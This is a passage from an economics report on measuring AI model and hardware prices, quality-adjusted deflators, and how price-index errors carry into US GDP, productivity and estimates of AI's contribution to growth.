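The decline then stopped. From January to July 2026 the index rose by an estimated 5%, though the interval runs from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%. GPU rents were rising in the same period, so more expensive computing may have kept providers from offering more for the same price, but Zhu's data can't be used to test that. The seven-month pause is also weak evidence about later prices, because the earlier decline came in steps.

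A change in the sample can look like a change in price, as it did in an early version of the study. That version covered prices through August 2026 and reported a decline of 0.73 a year. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages, which included many listings that the archive had never captured. The median price change was zero for the 203 models priced in both July and August. Zhu dropped August, and the estimated decline fell to 0.51 a year.

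### How much the benchmarks matter

Each model's capability is an estimate, and the result depends on how Zhu handles the error in those estimates. The method Zhu chose in advance draws 20 plausible values of each model's capability and averages over them, which tends to understate the link between price and capability. Using the point estimates ignores the error. A correction that pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of models that first appeared in the same month gives results between those of the other two methods.

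Some of the anchor benchmarks were suspect too. Of the nine that Zhu could check, six behaved differently for models released in different years. That can happen when test questions leak into training data, so that a model scores above its real ability. Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six. The annual price falls, with 95% intervals, were:

| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect ones |
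|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (chosen in advance) | 40% (10% to 59%) | 29% (a rise of 19% to a fall of 55%) |
| Correction towards the group average | 53% (35% to 66%) | 30% (0% to 51%) |
| Point estimates | 59% (45% to 70%) | 32% (4% to 51%) |

Removing the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation between the two scales is 0.998), but prices fell more slowly on the new scale because a hedonic index also depends on the distances between models. As with microprocessors, the regression uses the premium that customers pay for better products to value improvement over time. The premium per unit is smaller when the expensive models are further ahead of the cheap ones on the scale. Without the suspect benchmarks, the point estimate of the premium roughly halved, and so did the value of the same improvement.

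All six estimates are at least four times the matched-model rate, so a matched-model index very probably misses most of the fall in prices. It is still unclear whether the fall is nearer 30% or 60% a year, and Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct.

The index is also unweighted. For 56 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025, the hedonic index fell by 86% a year without weights and by 95% when Zhu weighted models by the tokens customers used. That sample is too small and unusual to use for correcting the main estimate, but it suggests that customers move towards models that have become cheap for their quality.

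The index relies on list prices and leaves out how many tokens a task takes. A model that reasons at length before answering may use several times as many tokens as one that answers at once. If the price per token falls 40% and a task needs twice as many tokens, it costs 20% more.

Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task using token counts from a fixed set of tests. A testing firm had measured the counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The estimated annual change in the log price per task was 0.31, 0.79 or −0.48, depending on the regression window, and every confidence interval included zero. The data don't show whether completed work became cheaper after quality adjustment.

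### A thirteen-fold fall and a 40% fall

In 2026, Epoch AI researchers Emberson and Roodman published a much faster rate of decline, estimating that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about thirteen-fold a year since 2023, or 92% a year. Zhu collects other such estimates, which range from five-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

These studies track the lowest price of reaching a fixed score. When a cheaper option appears, their measure switches to it at once, even if most customers don't. A deflator has to cover everything customers buy, so the two measures can differ widely.

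Suppose three models are on sale, with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 and prices of $1, $4 and $16 per million tokens. A year later their prices are unchanged, but a new model with a capability of 2 costs 31 cents. The lowest price for a capability of 2 has fallen by 92%. A matched-model index shows no change. An unweighted time-dummy regression, which spreads the new model's price advantage over the four models on sale, gives a fall of 47%. If the new model gets 80% of the weight in the second year and the old ones share the rest equally, the fall is 87%.

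The real gap has other causes as well. Zhu calculated the lowest price per token among models above two capability levels, which is closer to Epoch AI's approach, and those prices fell much less than thirteen-fold a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published a quality-adjusted index for an earlier period that also covers other kinds of model. In the table, the first four rows are Zhu's:

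| Measure | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models, per token | January 2025 – July 2026 | 7% |
| Hedonic index, per token | January 2025 – July 2026 | 40% |
| Cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, per token | January 2025 – July 2026 | 37% |
| Cheapest model above the 75th percentile of January 2025, per token | January 2025 – July 2026 | 57% |
| OECD quality-adjusted index | March 2023 – January 2025 | 58% |
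| Cheapest way to reach a given performance, per task (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 92% |

Epoch AI's figure also starts earlier and covers a different set of models. Zhu's data on cost per task include only 14 of the 87 models on its cost frontier. Epoch AI also counts savings from using a model differently, for example with less reasoning or a smaller token budget, which a price per token can't reflect.

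The thirteen-fold figure is useful for judging when a task that is too expensive today will become affordable. Using it to deflate all spending on AI models would overstate real growth, because customers do not always use the cheapest adequate model. If spending doubled in a year, real use would rise 26-fold by that measure and a little over three-fold by Zhu's main index.

### Software with AI built in

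Consumers mostly use AI models through software and subscriptions. BLS makes no explicit quality adjustment for software in the Consumer Price Index (CPI), but it does adjust smartphone prices for quality. In the first two years after that adjustment began in January 2018, the consumer index for telephones and similar goods fell 24%. It would have fallen 15% without the adjustment.

BEA uses the CPI for computer software and accessories to deflate the matching part of consumer spending. The price index for that category fell by about 5% a year for 25 years, but between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose by about 20%, a 73% annual rate. This added about two-thirds of a percentage point to the annualised rise in core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy, although software makes up only 1.2% of that basket.

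Barbarino and colleagues attribute part of the rise to measurement. The CPI category includes flash drives and blank discs, which BEA's category excludes. Flash drive prices had risen about 70% since November because data centres were competing for the same memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues estimate that blank media make up 30% of the CPI category, and subtracting their contribution reduces the category's rise from 73% to 52%.

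That step is questionable because, by the note's figures, blank media prices rose at a 71% annual rate and software prices at 74%, so taking blank media out of the index should leave it rising about as fast as before. Arriving at 52% amounts to assuming that 30% of BEA's category had no inflation. The category is 84% software and 16% hosting and related services. If hosting prices rose at their recent 1.9% a year, the combined rate would be about 63%.

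Adjusting for quality could matter more. Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of three families of AI models released over the same months and found an average improvement of 39% across 117 benchmark results. They assumed that a quarter of this gain reached consumer software, which reduces the rise in software prices from 74% to 31%. With their adjustment for blank media, prices in the whole category rise 22%, or only 1% if half of the gain reached consumers.

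Benchmark scores are a weak basis for valuing better models. A 39% higher score does not make a model worth 39% more, and gains in mathematics or coding may do little for someone writing letters. Zhu found that removing a few doubtful benchmarks halved the estimated value of better models. The shares that reach consumers are also assumptions, which Barbarino and colleagues offer as illustrations. Their scenarios range from a large price rise to almost none.

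Subscription prices are also hard to measure, because the customer pays a fixed fee while the seller's costs rise with each request. If customers use AI features more, the seller may raise the fee to cover the extra computing. Suppose a subscription goes from $20 to $25 a month while the customer makes twice as many AI requests. The price index records a 25% rise, but the customer pays 37.5% less per request.

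## Where a price error ends up in GDP and productivity

Investment counts what a country's firms buy, wherever the goods come from, while GDP counts what the country produces. If the price index for servers is wrong, real investment is wrong too. The effect on GDP depends on where the servers were made and who bought them.

### Home-made and imported servers

GDP adds up spending and then removes the part that went to foreign producers:

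GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

An imported server that costs $100,000 adds $100,000 to investment and $100,000 to imports, so it leaves GDP unchanged. BEA subtracts imports only because the other terms already include them.

Suppose servers account for 2% of GDP and their quality-adjusted price falls 20 percentage points a year faster than the index does. If American factories make all of them, measured GDP growth is too low by roughly the servers' share of GDP times the error:

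0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points a year

(If the index is flat and the true price falls 20%, the same spending buys 25% more, so the exact figure is about 0.45.) An economy with measured growth of 2% would really be growing at about 2.4%.

If all the servers are imported and the import price index has the same error, investment's contribution to growth is still 0.4 points too low, but so is the amount BEA subtracts for imports. The two errors cancel, so GDP growth is right even though investment growth is far too low. According to Strassner and Wasshausen, BEA used its import price index for computers to measure both computer imports and the imported computers in investment.

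The domestic and import indices can also have errors of different sizes. The table keeps servers at 2% of GDP, and the last three columns are in percentage points of GDP growth:

| Share made at home | Error in domestic index | Error in import index | Investment too low by | Imports too low by | GDP growth too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | – | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0% | – | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
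| 30% | 20 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 10 | 20 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 20 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Only an error in the domestic index affects GDP here. An error of any size in the import index leaves the last column unchanged, as long as BEA uses that index for both investment and imports.

The import price index for computers is probably less accurate than the domestic one. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that the import index for personal computers had fallen 14 percentage points a year more slowly than the domestic index since 1995. This implies that imported computers became steadily more expensive relative to American ones, yet their share of the market rose from 50% to 90%. More than 60% of the import index by value came from prices charged between parts of the same company,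 and the method BLS generally used to link in new models couldn't capture a fall in quality-adjusted prices. So the official figures for real investment in computers are less reliable than those for GDP.

Price errors for an imported product don't cancel out in GDP when BEA uses different indices for consumption and imports. For televisions, it uses the consumer price index for household purchases and the import price index for imports. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consumer measure for televisions fell 15.4% a year between 1997 and 2023, while the import index for audio and video equipment has fallen 2.9% a year since 2005. If the consumer measure is right, an imported television adds more to real consumption growth than BEA subtracts as imports, so measured GDP growth is too high. With such goods at 0.5% of GDP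 and a gap of 12 percentage points between the two indices' annual declines, the overstatement is 0.06 percentage points a year.

Some errors in GDP don't come from price indices. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them. The income from the design work belongs in American GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) points out that if the accounts don't record all of that income as exports of services, they understate what America contributes to the hardware it imports.

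### Chips and cloud services

GDP doesn't count the processor inside a server separately, because the price of the server already covers it. An error in the processor's price therefore affects GDP only through exports and imports of processors. In 2016 Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf judged that American trade in semiconductors was roughly balanced, so the errors in microprocessor prices that Byrne had documented with Oliner and Sichel had little direct effect on GDP.

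Errors in the price of cloud services bought by firms mostly cancel out in the same way. Suppose a retailer pays a cloud company $10 million, and the true price of computing has fallen 30% while the index has stayed flat. The retailer is getting computing worth $14.3 million at the old price, but the statistics record only $10 million. This makes the cloud company's measured value added (its output minus the inputs it buys) $4.3 million too low. The retailer's is $4.3 million too high, because it used more inputs than the statistics show. GDP is right, but the cloud company looks less productive than it is and the retailer looks more productive.

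The errors don't cancel when the buyer is a final user. Carpinelli and colleagues list four such cases: a consumer pays for a ChatGPT subscription, an AI company rents cloud computing to train a model and records the cost as research investment, a government department runs its models on a commercial cloud, and a foreign firm rents computing in an American data centre. Exports of computer services, which include this last case, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 11% more than a year earlier.

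Nobody publishes how purchases of computing split between final users and other firms. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that final users buy a large share of AI computing, because few companies outside the AI industry use much of it yet. This assumption is less likely to hold for the cloud as a whole, where conventional services such as web hosting probably still bring in most of the revenue.

Services could soon matter more for this problem than hardware. By the same paper's estimate, a rack with 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building, power and cooling. It rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at quoted prices and costs about $0.2 million a year to run, so a fully used rack would earn more in its first year than it cost to deploy. Large customers pay less than quoted prices, so the real payback is probably slower. The rental revenue also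 comes from production in the United States, whereas most of the rack is imported.

An error in the price of AI services would therefore affect measured GDP in full wherever final users buy them. In Zhu's data on AI models, the matched-model and hedonic indices differed by 33 percentage points a year. If final users spent 1% of GDP on such services and the official index overstated price growth by 30 percentage points a year, measured GDP growth would be 0.3 percentage points too low.

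### From GDP to productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Growth accounting splits output growth into the parts that come from more labour, more capital and everything else:

output growth = labour share × labour growth + capital share × capital growth + TFP growth

The shares are the parts of total income that go to workers and to the owners of capital. Economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP) by subtraction, so any error in the other terms ends up in it.

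Suppose computing equipment earns 3% of national income, all of it is imported, and its stock grows 20 percentage points a year faster than measured. Measured GDP growth is still correct, because the errors in investment and imports cancel. But firms use more equipment than statisticians count to produce that output, so capital contributes 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points more to growth, and TFP growth is 0.6 points lower, than measured.

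If the servers are made at home, output growth also rises, by 0.4 points in the example. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf write the long-run change in TFP growth as:

(investment share − capital share) × error = (0.02 − 0.03) × 20 = −0.2 points

Correcting the price of capital goods tends to lower TFP growth in the long run, even in a country that makes all of them itself, because the owners of capital normally earn more than firms reinvest.

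The first few years can look different. Output responds at once to better investment figures, but the stock of capital takes time to build up. Suppose a third of the measured stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year and measured investment only replaces it, while true investment grows 20% a year:

| Correction, in percentage points | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
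| Growth of computing capital | +6.7 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +20.0 |
| TFP growth, all servers imported | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| TFP growth, all servers home-made | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

Early in a hardware boom, a price error can make a producing country's TFP growth look too low, then too high a few years later. In an importing country, TFP growth looks too high throughout.

For the importer, the correction barely changes labour productivity and only moves part of its growth from TFP to capital. Part of measured TFP may therefore be better hardware that the statistics missed, which matters to anyone looking for signs that AI is making firms more efficient. The FRED Blog (2026) similarly notes that data centres can raise labour productivity by adding capital, but that their effect on TFP is uncertain.

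Recent TFP growth is small enough for such corrections to matter. According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%. The full correction from the example would lower TFP growth to about −0.5%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI's effect on aggregate productivity was still small, and that the recent pickup probably reflected factors that predate generative AI.

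### Did bad prices cause the productivity slowdown?

American labour productivity grew quickly from 1995 to 2004, then annual growth fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Syverson calculated that if this slowdown lasted 25 years, it would compound to a 45% difference in income per person. Official computer prices began falling more slowly at around the same time, so some economists suspected that fast growth had continued and the statistics had missed it.

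Mismeasurement can explain the productivity slowdown after 2004 only if the statistics missed more growth after 2004 than before. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf tested this by building consistent price indices for the whole period. For servers, they averaged the official index with a price per machine adjusted for SPEC benchmark scores. Their index fell 10 percentage points a year faster than BEA's. For storage, the official producer price index fell 12% a year, while the price per gigabyte of hard disk fell 35% a year.

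Their combined price index for computers and peripherals fell 27.3% a year from 1995 to 2004, while the official index fell 19.3%. From 2004 to 2014, theirs fell 18.6% a year and the official index fell 6.6%, so the error grew from 8 percentage points a year to 12.

Its effect on GDP shrank anyway, because production had moved abroad. American production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. Multiplying each share by the error for computers gives a rough idea of the effect: about 0.23 points of annual growth in the earlier period and 0.06 in the later one. Their full calculation also includes new prices for communications equipment and semiconductors:

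| Growth per year, US business sector | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, published | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 |
| Labour productivity, corrected | 3.53% | 1.57% | 1.96 |
| TFP, published | 1.82% | 0.49% | 1.33 |
| TFP, corrected | 1.91% | 0.45% | 1.46 |

Correcting the prices raises labour productivity growth in both periods, but more in the first, so the slowdown becomes slightly larger. The correction to TFP growth changes sign, from +0.09 percentage points in the first period to −0.04 in the second. This fits the growth-accounting example, since after 2004 the United States used a lot of computing equipment but made much less of it.

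The result holds even with larger errors in software prices. In one test, Byrne and colleagues assumed that software prices had fallen 5 points a year faster than measured, but only after 2004, which should favour the view that the slowdown comes from mismeasurement. This raised labour productivity growth after 2004 by only about 0.1 points and hardly changed TFP. They were nevertheless less confident about the later period, because software and specialised equipment, whose prices are hard to measure, had grown to 68% of investment in information technology.

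### Comparing consumer and producer prices

Atalay and colleagues studied only manufacturing, where the official figures are especially odd. Manufacturing TFP grew 1.2% a year from 1987 to 2009, faster than in the rest of the private economy, then fell slightly through 2023. Nearly all the earlier growth came from one industry, computers and electronic products, whose TFP grew 7.4% a year between 1997 and 2009 but only 1.2% a year afterwards.

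Atalay and colleagues compared existing price indices instead of collecting new data on products. Many manufactured goods have a consumer price index as well as producer and import price indices. BLS uses hedonic adjustment for 36 of the 273 basic categories in the CPI but for only three in the PPI, so they treat the consumer indices as the better guide to quality. For durable goods, producer and import prices rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices between 1997 and 2023. The gap was 1.1 points for nondurable goods and 0.5 for all consumer spending.

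The gap can't be added directly to productivity growth, because manufacturers also buy goods whose prices are wrong. To allow for this, they calculated TFP from prices:

TFP growth = weighted growth of input prices − growth of output price

A firm that can cut its prices while the prices it pays for inputs stay the same must have become more efficient. Suppose a phone maker's output price index is flat when the quality-adjusted price really falls 10%. That error alone would make the firm's measured TFP growth 10 points too low. If electronic parts make up half its costs and their price index has the same error, measured TFP growth is only 5 points too low, because the growth of its inputs is understated too. For a hotel chain, the statistics may measure room prices correctly but overstate the price of the televisions it buys. They then understate its inputs and overstate its TFP growth.

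Atalay and colleagues traced these effects through the whole economy with tables of what each industry buys from the others:

| Sector, 1997–2023 | Error in official TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Computers and electronic products | 5.51 too low |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 1.38 too low |
| Nondurable goods manufacturing | 0.35 too low |
| All manufacturing | 0.65 too low |
| Outside manufacturing | 0.25 too high |

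Corrected manufacturing TFP grew 2.0% a year between 1997 and 2009 and 0.5% a year between 2009 and 2023. Without the correction, it fell slightly in the second period. The slowdown remains after the correction because the error was about as large before 2009 as after it.

The estimates depend on how wrong the import indices are. The main calculation assumes their error is 1.5 times that of the domestic indices. If it is 2.5 times, the figure for all manufacturing falls from 0.65 to 0.44 points. Weighting industries by their total output instead of their sales to consumers gives 0.60.

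A larger doubt is whether consumer prices are the right benchmark. Atalay and colleagues acknowledge that the consumer index may overstate quality improvements, although the few studies with detailed product data suggest it understates them. Consumers and firms also buy different goods within the same category, so phones may really have fallen in price faster than the network equipment that carriers buy. Atalay and colleagues' results held when they kept only categories sold mainly to consumers.

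The method works least well for AI hardware, because households don't buy servers with eight accelerators, so there is no consumer index to compare with the producer index. Within the computer and electronics industry, the errors were largest for communications and audio-video equipment and smaller for computers. The smaller error for computers is not evidence that the server index is nearly right, since consumers mostly buy laptops and desktops.

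The two studies' findings are consistent because they cover different parts of the economy. Atalay and colleagues found that better prices raise TFP a lot in manufacturing. Byrne and colleagues found that better prices hardly change TFP in the business sector as a whole, because they raise TFP growth in the industries that produce information technology and lower it in those that use it, and these effects largely offset each other. Since most American output comes from outside manufacturing, the estimates from Atalay and colleagues suggest, if anything, that official TFP growth for the whole economy is slightly too high.

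Both studies also find that official statistics miss improvements in quality, but that this doesn't explain why productivity slowed. Errors in hardware prices could explain a new acceleration only if they have recently grown a lot and the United States now makes far more of its own equipment. The 2014 production share of 0.5% is old, and a large American server industry would increase the effect on GDP.

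### How much of US growth comes from AI

Estimates of AI's share of recent American growth range from almost nothing to almost all of it. Most of the difference comes from imports.

The best-known high figure is Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation, reported by Fortune (2025), that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributed 1.3 percentage points of roughly 2% growth over three quarters to AI investment, without mentioning imports.

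Other estimates subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than a percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points, and the three quarters averaged about 20% of GDP growth. Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve made a similar calculation for later quarters, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, calculated one figure in several ways.

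| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, citing Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | – |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | More than 1 point | About 0.3 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | About 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

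Econbrowser found that in the third quarter of 2026, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from GDP growth as AI spending added, while real investment in computers was growing at an annual rate of more than 37%.

The adjustment is so large because the imports are so large. AI-related products rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to research by the Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh cited by Axios. They added $200 billion to the trade deficit, according to a Fed study reported in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Bove, 2026).

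Subtracting imports is right for measuring American production, but it can't be done precisely because the trade figures don't separate imported computers that went to firms from those that went to consumers. Soto and colleagues multiply computer imports by capital goods' share of combined capital and consumer goods imports. If a country imports $100 billion of capital goods and $60 billion of consumer goods, they subtract 62.5% of its computer imports.

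Timing can also distort a single quarter. If a server arrives in December and a data centre installs it in January, the import counts in the fourth quarter and the investment in the first quarter of the next year. In between, the server is in inventories, which these estimates leave out, so AI's net contribution looks too small in one quarter and too large in the next. This may explain part of the jump from 0.14 to 0.73 points. A yearly average is more reliable.

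The choice of which spending to include matters less. Before subtracting imports, the share of growth is 50% under Knightley's broadest definition, which covers all information-processing equipment, including medical instruments and photocopiers, and 44% if only computers and software are counted.

An error in the price index for imported servers fully affects a gross estimate, so 92% is too high as a measure of American production but may be too low as a measure of how much equipment firms added. The error cancels in a net estimate if statisticians use the same index for investment and imports.

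Knightley instead deflated trade with a producer price index for electronic components, because chip prices had surged. Suppose spending on imported AI hardware rises 50% in a year and amounts to 2% of GDP. If the price index for that hardware rises 8%, real imports grow 39%. Using a components index that rises 25% lowers that growth to 20% and makes AI's net contribution to GDP growth look 0.4 percentage points larger, even though nothing else has changed.

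Even a correct net contribution doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Furman told Fortune that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) later used the Federal Reserve's main model to simulate the American economy without the data-centre boom. It estimated that the boom had raised the level of GDP by about 0.3%, or by about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The simulation left out any productivity gains from using AI.

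Carpinelli and colleagues also added up the output of the industries involved instead of their investment, which avoids subtracting imports. Technology industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the first half. This method includes the services that older data centres sell, but also counts a lot of ordinary computing.

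### Why chained dollars don't add up

Some estimates are wrong because they treat chained dollars like ordinary dollars. Changes in a category's chained-dollar level measure its growth, but the categories' levels do not add up to chained-dollar GDP, and dividing a category's level by that GDP figure does not give its share of the economy.

Suppose an economy spends $1,000 in the reference year, $100 of it on computers. Over the next ten years, computer prices fall 20% a year and firms keep spending $100 a year on them, so they buy 25% more each year. The prices and quantities of everything else stay the same.

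| | Reference year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, dollars spent | 100 | 100 |
| Computers, chained dollars | 100 | 931 |
| Everything else, chained dollars | 900 | 900 |
| Sum of the two | 1,000 | 1,831 |
| GDP, chained dollars | 1,000 | 1,252 |

The parts of GDP add up to 46% more than the total. Computers seem to make up 74% of GDP (931 ÷ 1,252), but firms spend only 10% of their money on them. Multiplying that 74% by the 25% growth of computers would give a contribution of 18.6 points to growth, although the economy grows only 2.3% a year.

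The chained GDP figure is much lower because BEA updates the price weights every period. By the tenth year a computer costs about a tenth of what it did at the start, so each additional one counts for about a tenth as much.

The right way to calculate a contribution is to start from spending in current dollars. Soto and colleagues multiply a category's share of nominal GDP in the previous quarter by its real growth, then make a small correction for compounding at annual rates. In the example, this gives about 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points, close to the actual growth of 2.3%. The two differ because BEA also uses the second year's prices.

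Adding chained dollars causes less distortion when relative prices have changed little. BEA's price index for computer investment was only slightly above its 2017 level in 2025, so the chained-dollar level of computer investment is close to the dollars spent. But other prices have risen since 2017. If the GDP price index has risen 30%, computer investment worth 1% of GDP would appear to be about 1.25% when measured in chained dollars. If BEA corrected the computer index to show a steep fall, the distortion would be large again.

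Even the correct formula becomes less reliable when growth is very fast. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, put the output of the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of GDP. They estimated that, after adjusting for quality, this output was growing about 2,600% a year, which makes each year's output about 27 times the previous year's. The adjustment includes more data-centre capacity, better hardware and, above all, better algorithms.

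Suppose spending on AI also grew by half and the rest of the economy didn't change. GDP growth would be 20.8% at the first year's prices and 1.2% at the second year's. BEA's method takes the geometric mean, 10.5%. Doing the same calculation for each of four quarters and linking the results gives about 3.6%. The AI sector is the same in all four cases, so the differences in measured growth come from the choice of weights.

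Even 3.6% is too high an estimate for GDP, because other firms use much of that output as an input. The 2,600% figure counts improvements in full, though many customers may not value them in proportion. The same applies to the thirteen-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given AI performance.

### Countries that make the hardware

For a country that exports AI hardware, an error in the export price index goes into GDP, because investment at home doesn't contain a matching one. The imported parts that go into the hardware offset some of it:

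error in GDP growth ≈ export share × export price error − import share × import price error

Suppose a country exports servers worth 20% of GDP each year and imports parts worth 12% of GDP to build them. If the price indices for both fall 10 points a year too slowly, measured GDP growth is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 points too low. If only the import index is wrong, measured growth is 1.2 points too high, because the country appears to build better servers from the same parts.

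A price error of a given size can distort measured growth much more in Korea and Taiwan than in the United States, because Samsung makes memory and processors in Korea and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. It therefore matters how each country's statisticians adjust prices for quality.

Memory prices are the easiest to adjust for quality, because a memory chip's main purpose is to store a known number of bits. When BEA introduced a quality-adjusted index for memory chips in 1996, it calculated the price per bit separately for seven types of chip and then combined the results (Strassner and Wasshausen). Soto and colleagues use two export price indices from the Bank of Korea, one for DRAM and one for semiconductors as a whole.

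Pricing the types of memory separately matters a great deal now that producers are switching to high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data faster than ordinary memory of the same capacity and sells for more. Suppose a Korean firm exports 100 units of ordinary memory at $1 each. A year later it exports 50 units at $1 and 50 units of high-bandwidth memory with the same capacity at $4 each, so its revenue rises from $100 to $250. If statisticians use the average price per bit, their price index rises 150% and real exports don't grow. When they instead price the two types separately and treat the price gap as a difference in quality, the index doesn't change and real exports grow 150%. If part of the $4 reflects scarcity, real growth is somewhere between zero and 150%.

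Processors are harder, partly because TSMC makes chips that other companies design and charges them for each wafer, the disc of silicon on which the chips are made. Suppose a new manufacturing process raises the price of a wafer by 20% but fits 60% more computing capacity on it. The price per unit of capacity then falls 25% (1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75). An index that compares wafers directly shows a 20% rise. An index that waits until both processes are on sale and treats the price gap between them as a difference in quality shows no change.

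Taiwan's statisticians face the same questions about finished servers as American statisticians do, and the two may measure the price of the same shipment differently. Suppose Taiwan's statisticians find that the price of an exported server fell 15%, while the American import price index for the same machine stays flat. Taiwan's accounts then show a larger increase in real exports than America's show in real imports. Adding up the two countries' GDP counts the difference as world growth, even though it would disappear if both countries used the same price index.

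Fast growth in an exporting country is therefore useful evidence about the AI build-out, but differences between countries may partly reflect their statistical methods. Export revenue in dollars doesn't depend on quality adjustment, so it offers a first check. If two countries report similar growth in revenue from the same kind of chip but very different growth in real exports, the likely reason is a difference between their price indices.

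## Reading growth indicators when hardware prices are uncertain

An error in a price index can distort real investment and real GDP, the figures people quote most often as signs of AI-driven growth, but not indicators such as export revenue in dollars.

### Which indicators depend on a price index

Real computer investment is the growth indicator most exposed to uncertainty about hardware prices, because it is spending divided by a price index. Spending on computers rose 72% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), while the price index for computers rose 5% (FRED). BEA's *Real gross private domestic investment* puts real growth at 65%. If quality-adjusted prices had fallen 24%, the long-run pace for GPUs, the same spending would have meant real growth of 127%.

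Soto and colleagues include semiconductor industrial production, a Federal Reserve index of American output of chips and other electronic components, in their list of AI indicators. The index measures real output, so it has the same weakness. Counting chips misses improvements in their quality, and deflating chip makers' revenue carries any error in the chip price index into the output figure.

Real GDP and TFP are partly exposed to errors in hardware prices, GDP through domestically made hardware and TFP through both domestic and imported hardware. Soto and colleagues also compare productivity across industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI, but they warn that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort measured output.

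Figures in current dollars need no deflator. They include BEA's nominal computer investment, the Census Bureau's data-centre construction series and the capital spending that companies report to investors. Company figures cover more than computing hardware, though. Servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Companies that lease data centres instead of building them report less capital spending. Dollar figures also rise in a shortage, when buyers pay more for the same machines.

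Physical quantities, such as the number of chips shipped, installed computing capacity and electricity use, avoid that last problem. A count of chips treats an old accelerator and a new one as equal. Capacity is usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same arithmetic. This conversion requires no price, but it does require a choice of performance measure, and counting operations misses improvements in memory. Electricity use understates growth in capacity because each generation of chips does more work per watt.

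Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff working paper, estimated several of these for the United States. They started from projections of data centres' electricity use, converted the power into working hours for each type of chip, and multiplied the hours by rental rates:

| US AI computing, 2025 | Growth over 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cost of electricity | 102% |
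| Spending on computing | 142% |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted AI output | 2,271% |

Only the last row uses a quality-adjusted deflator, and its figure is more than ten times the one above it. Dividing growth in spending by growth in capacity (2.42 ÷ 3.14) implies that the price of computing capacity fell 23% in 2025, when the official server index was flat. Korinek and McKelvey estimated spending by holding the rent of each chip type constant, not by recording what firms paid, so their method would miss a rise in rents like that of 2026. As a check, they used worldwide chip sales, which gave spending growth of 166%. That figure covers more countries, and they consider the two estimates consistent.

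### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether official data show information technology driving the economy towards a singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year. In his theory, this depends on whether firms can easily replace labour and other inputs with computing. If they can, computing takes a growing share of all inputs, and because computers help to produce more computers, growth keeps accelerating. If they can't, cheaper computing eventually stops mattering, because the economy still needs the inputs that have not improved.

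The elasticity of substitution measures how firms respond to cheaper computing. When it is above one, they spend a larger share of their budget on computing as its price falls. Nordhaus's 2017 draft, whose data end in 2014 or 2015, reports these results. The last column adds the effect a flat deflator would have if the true price of computing were falling.

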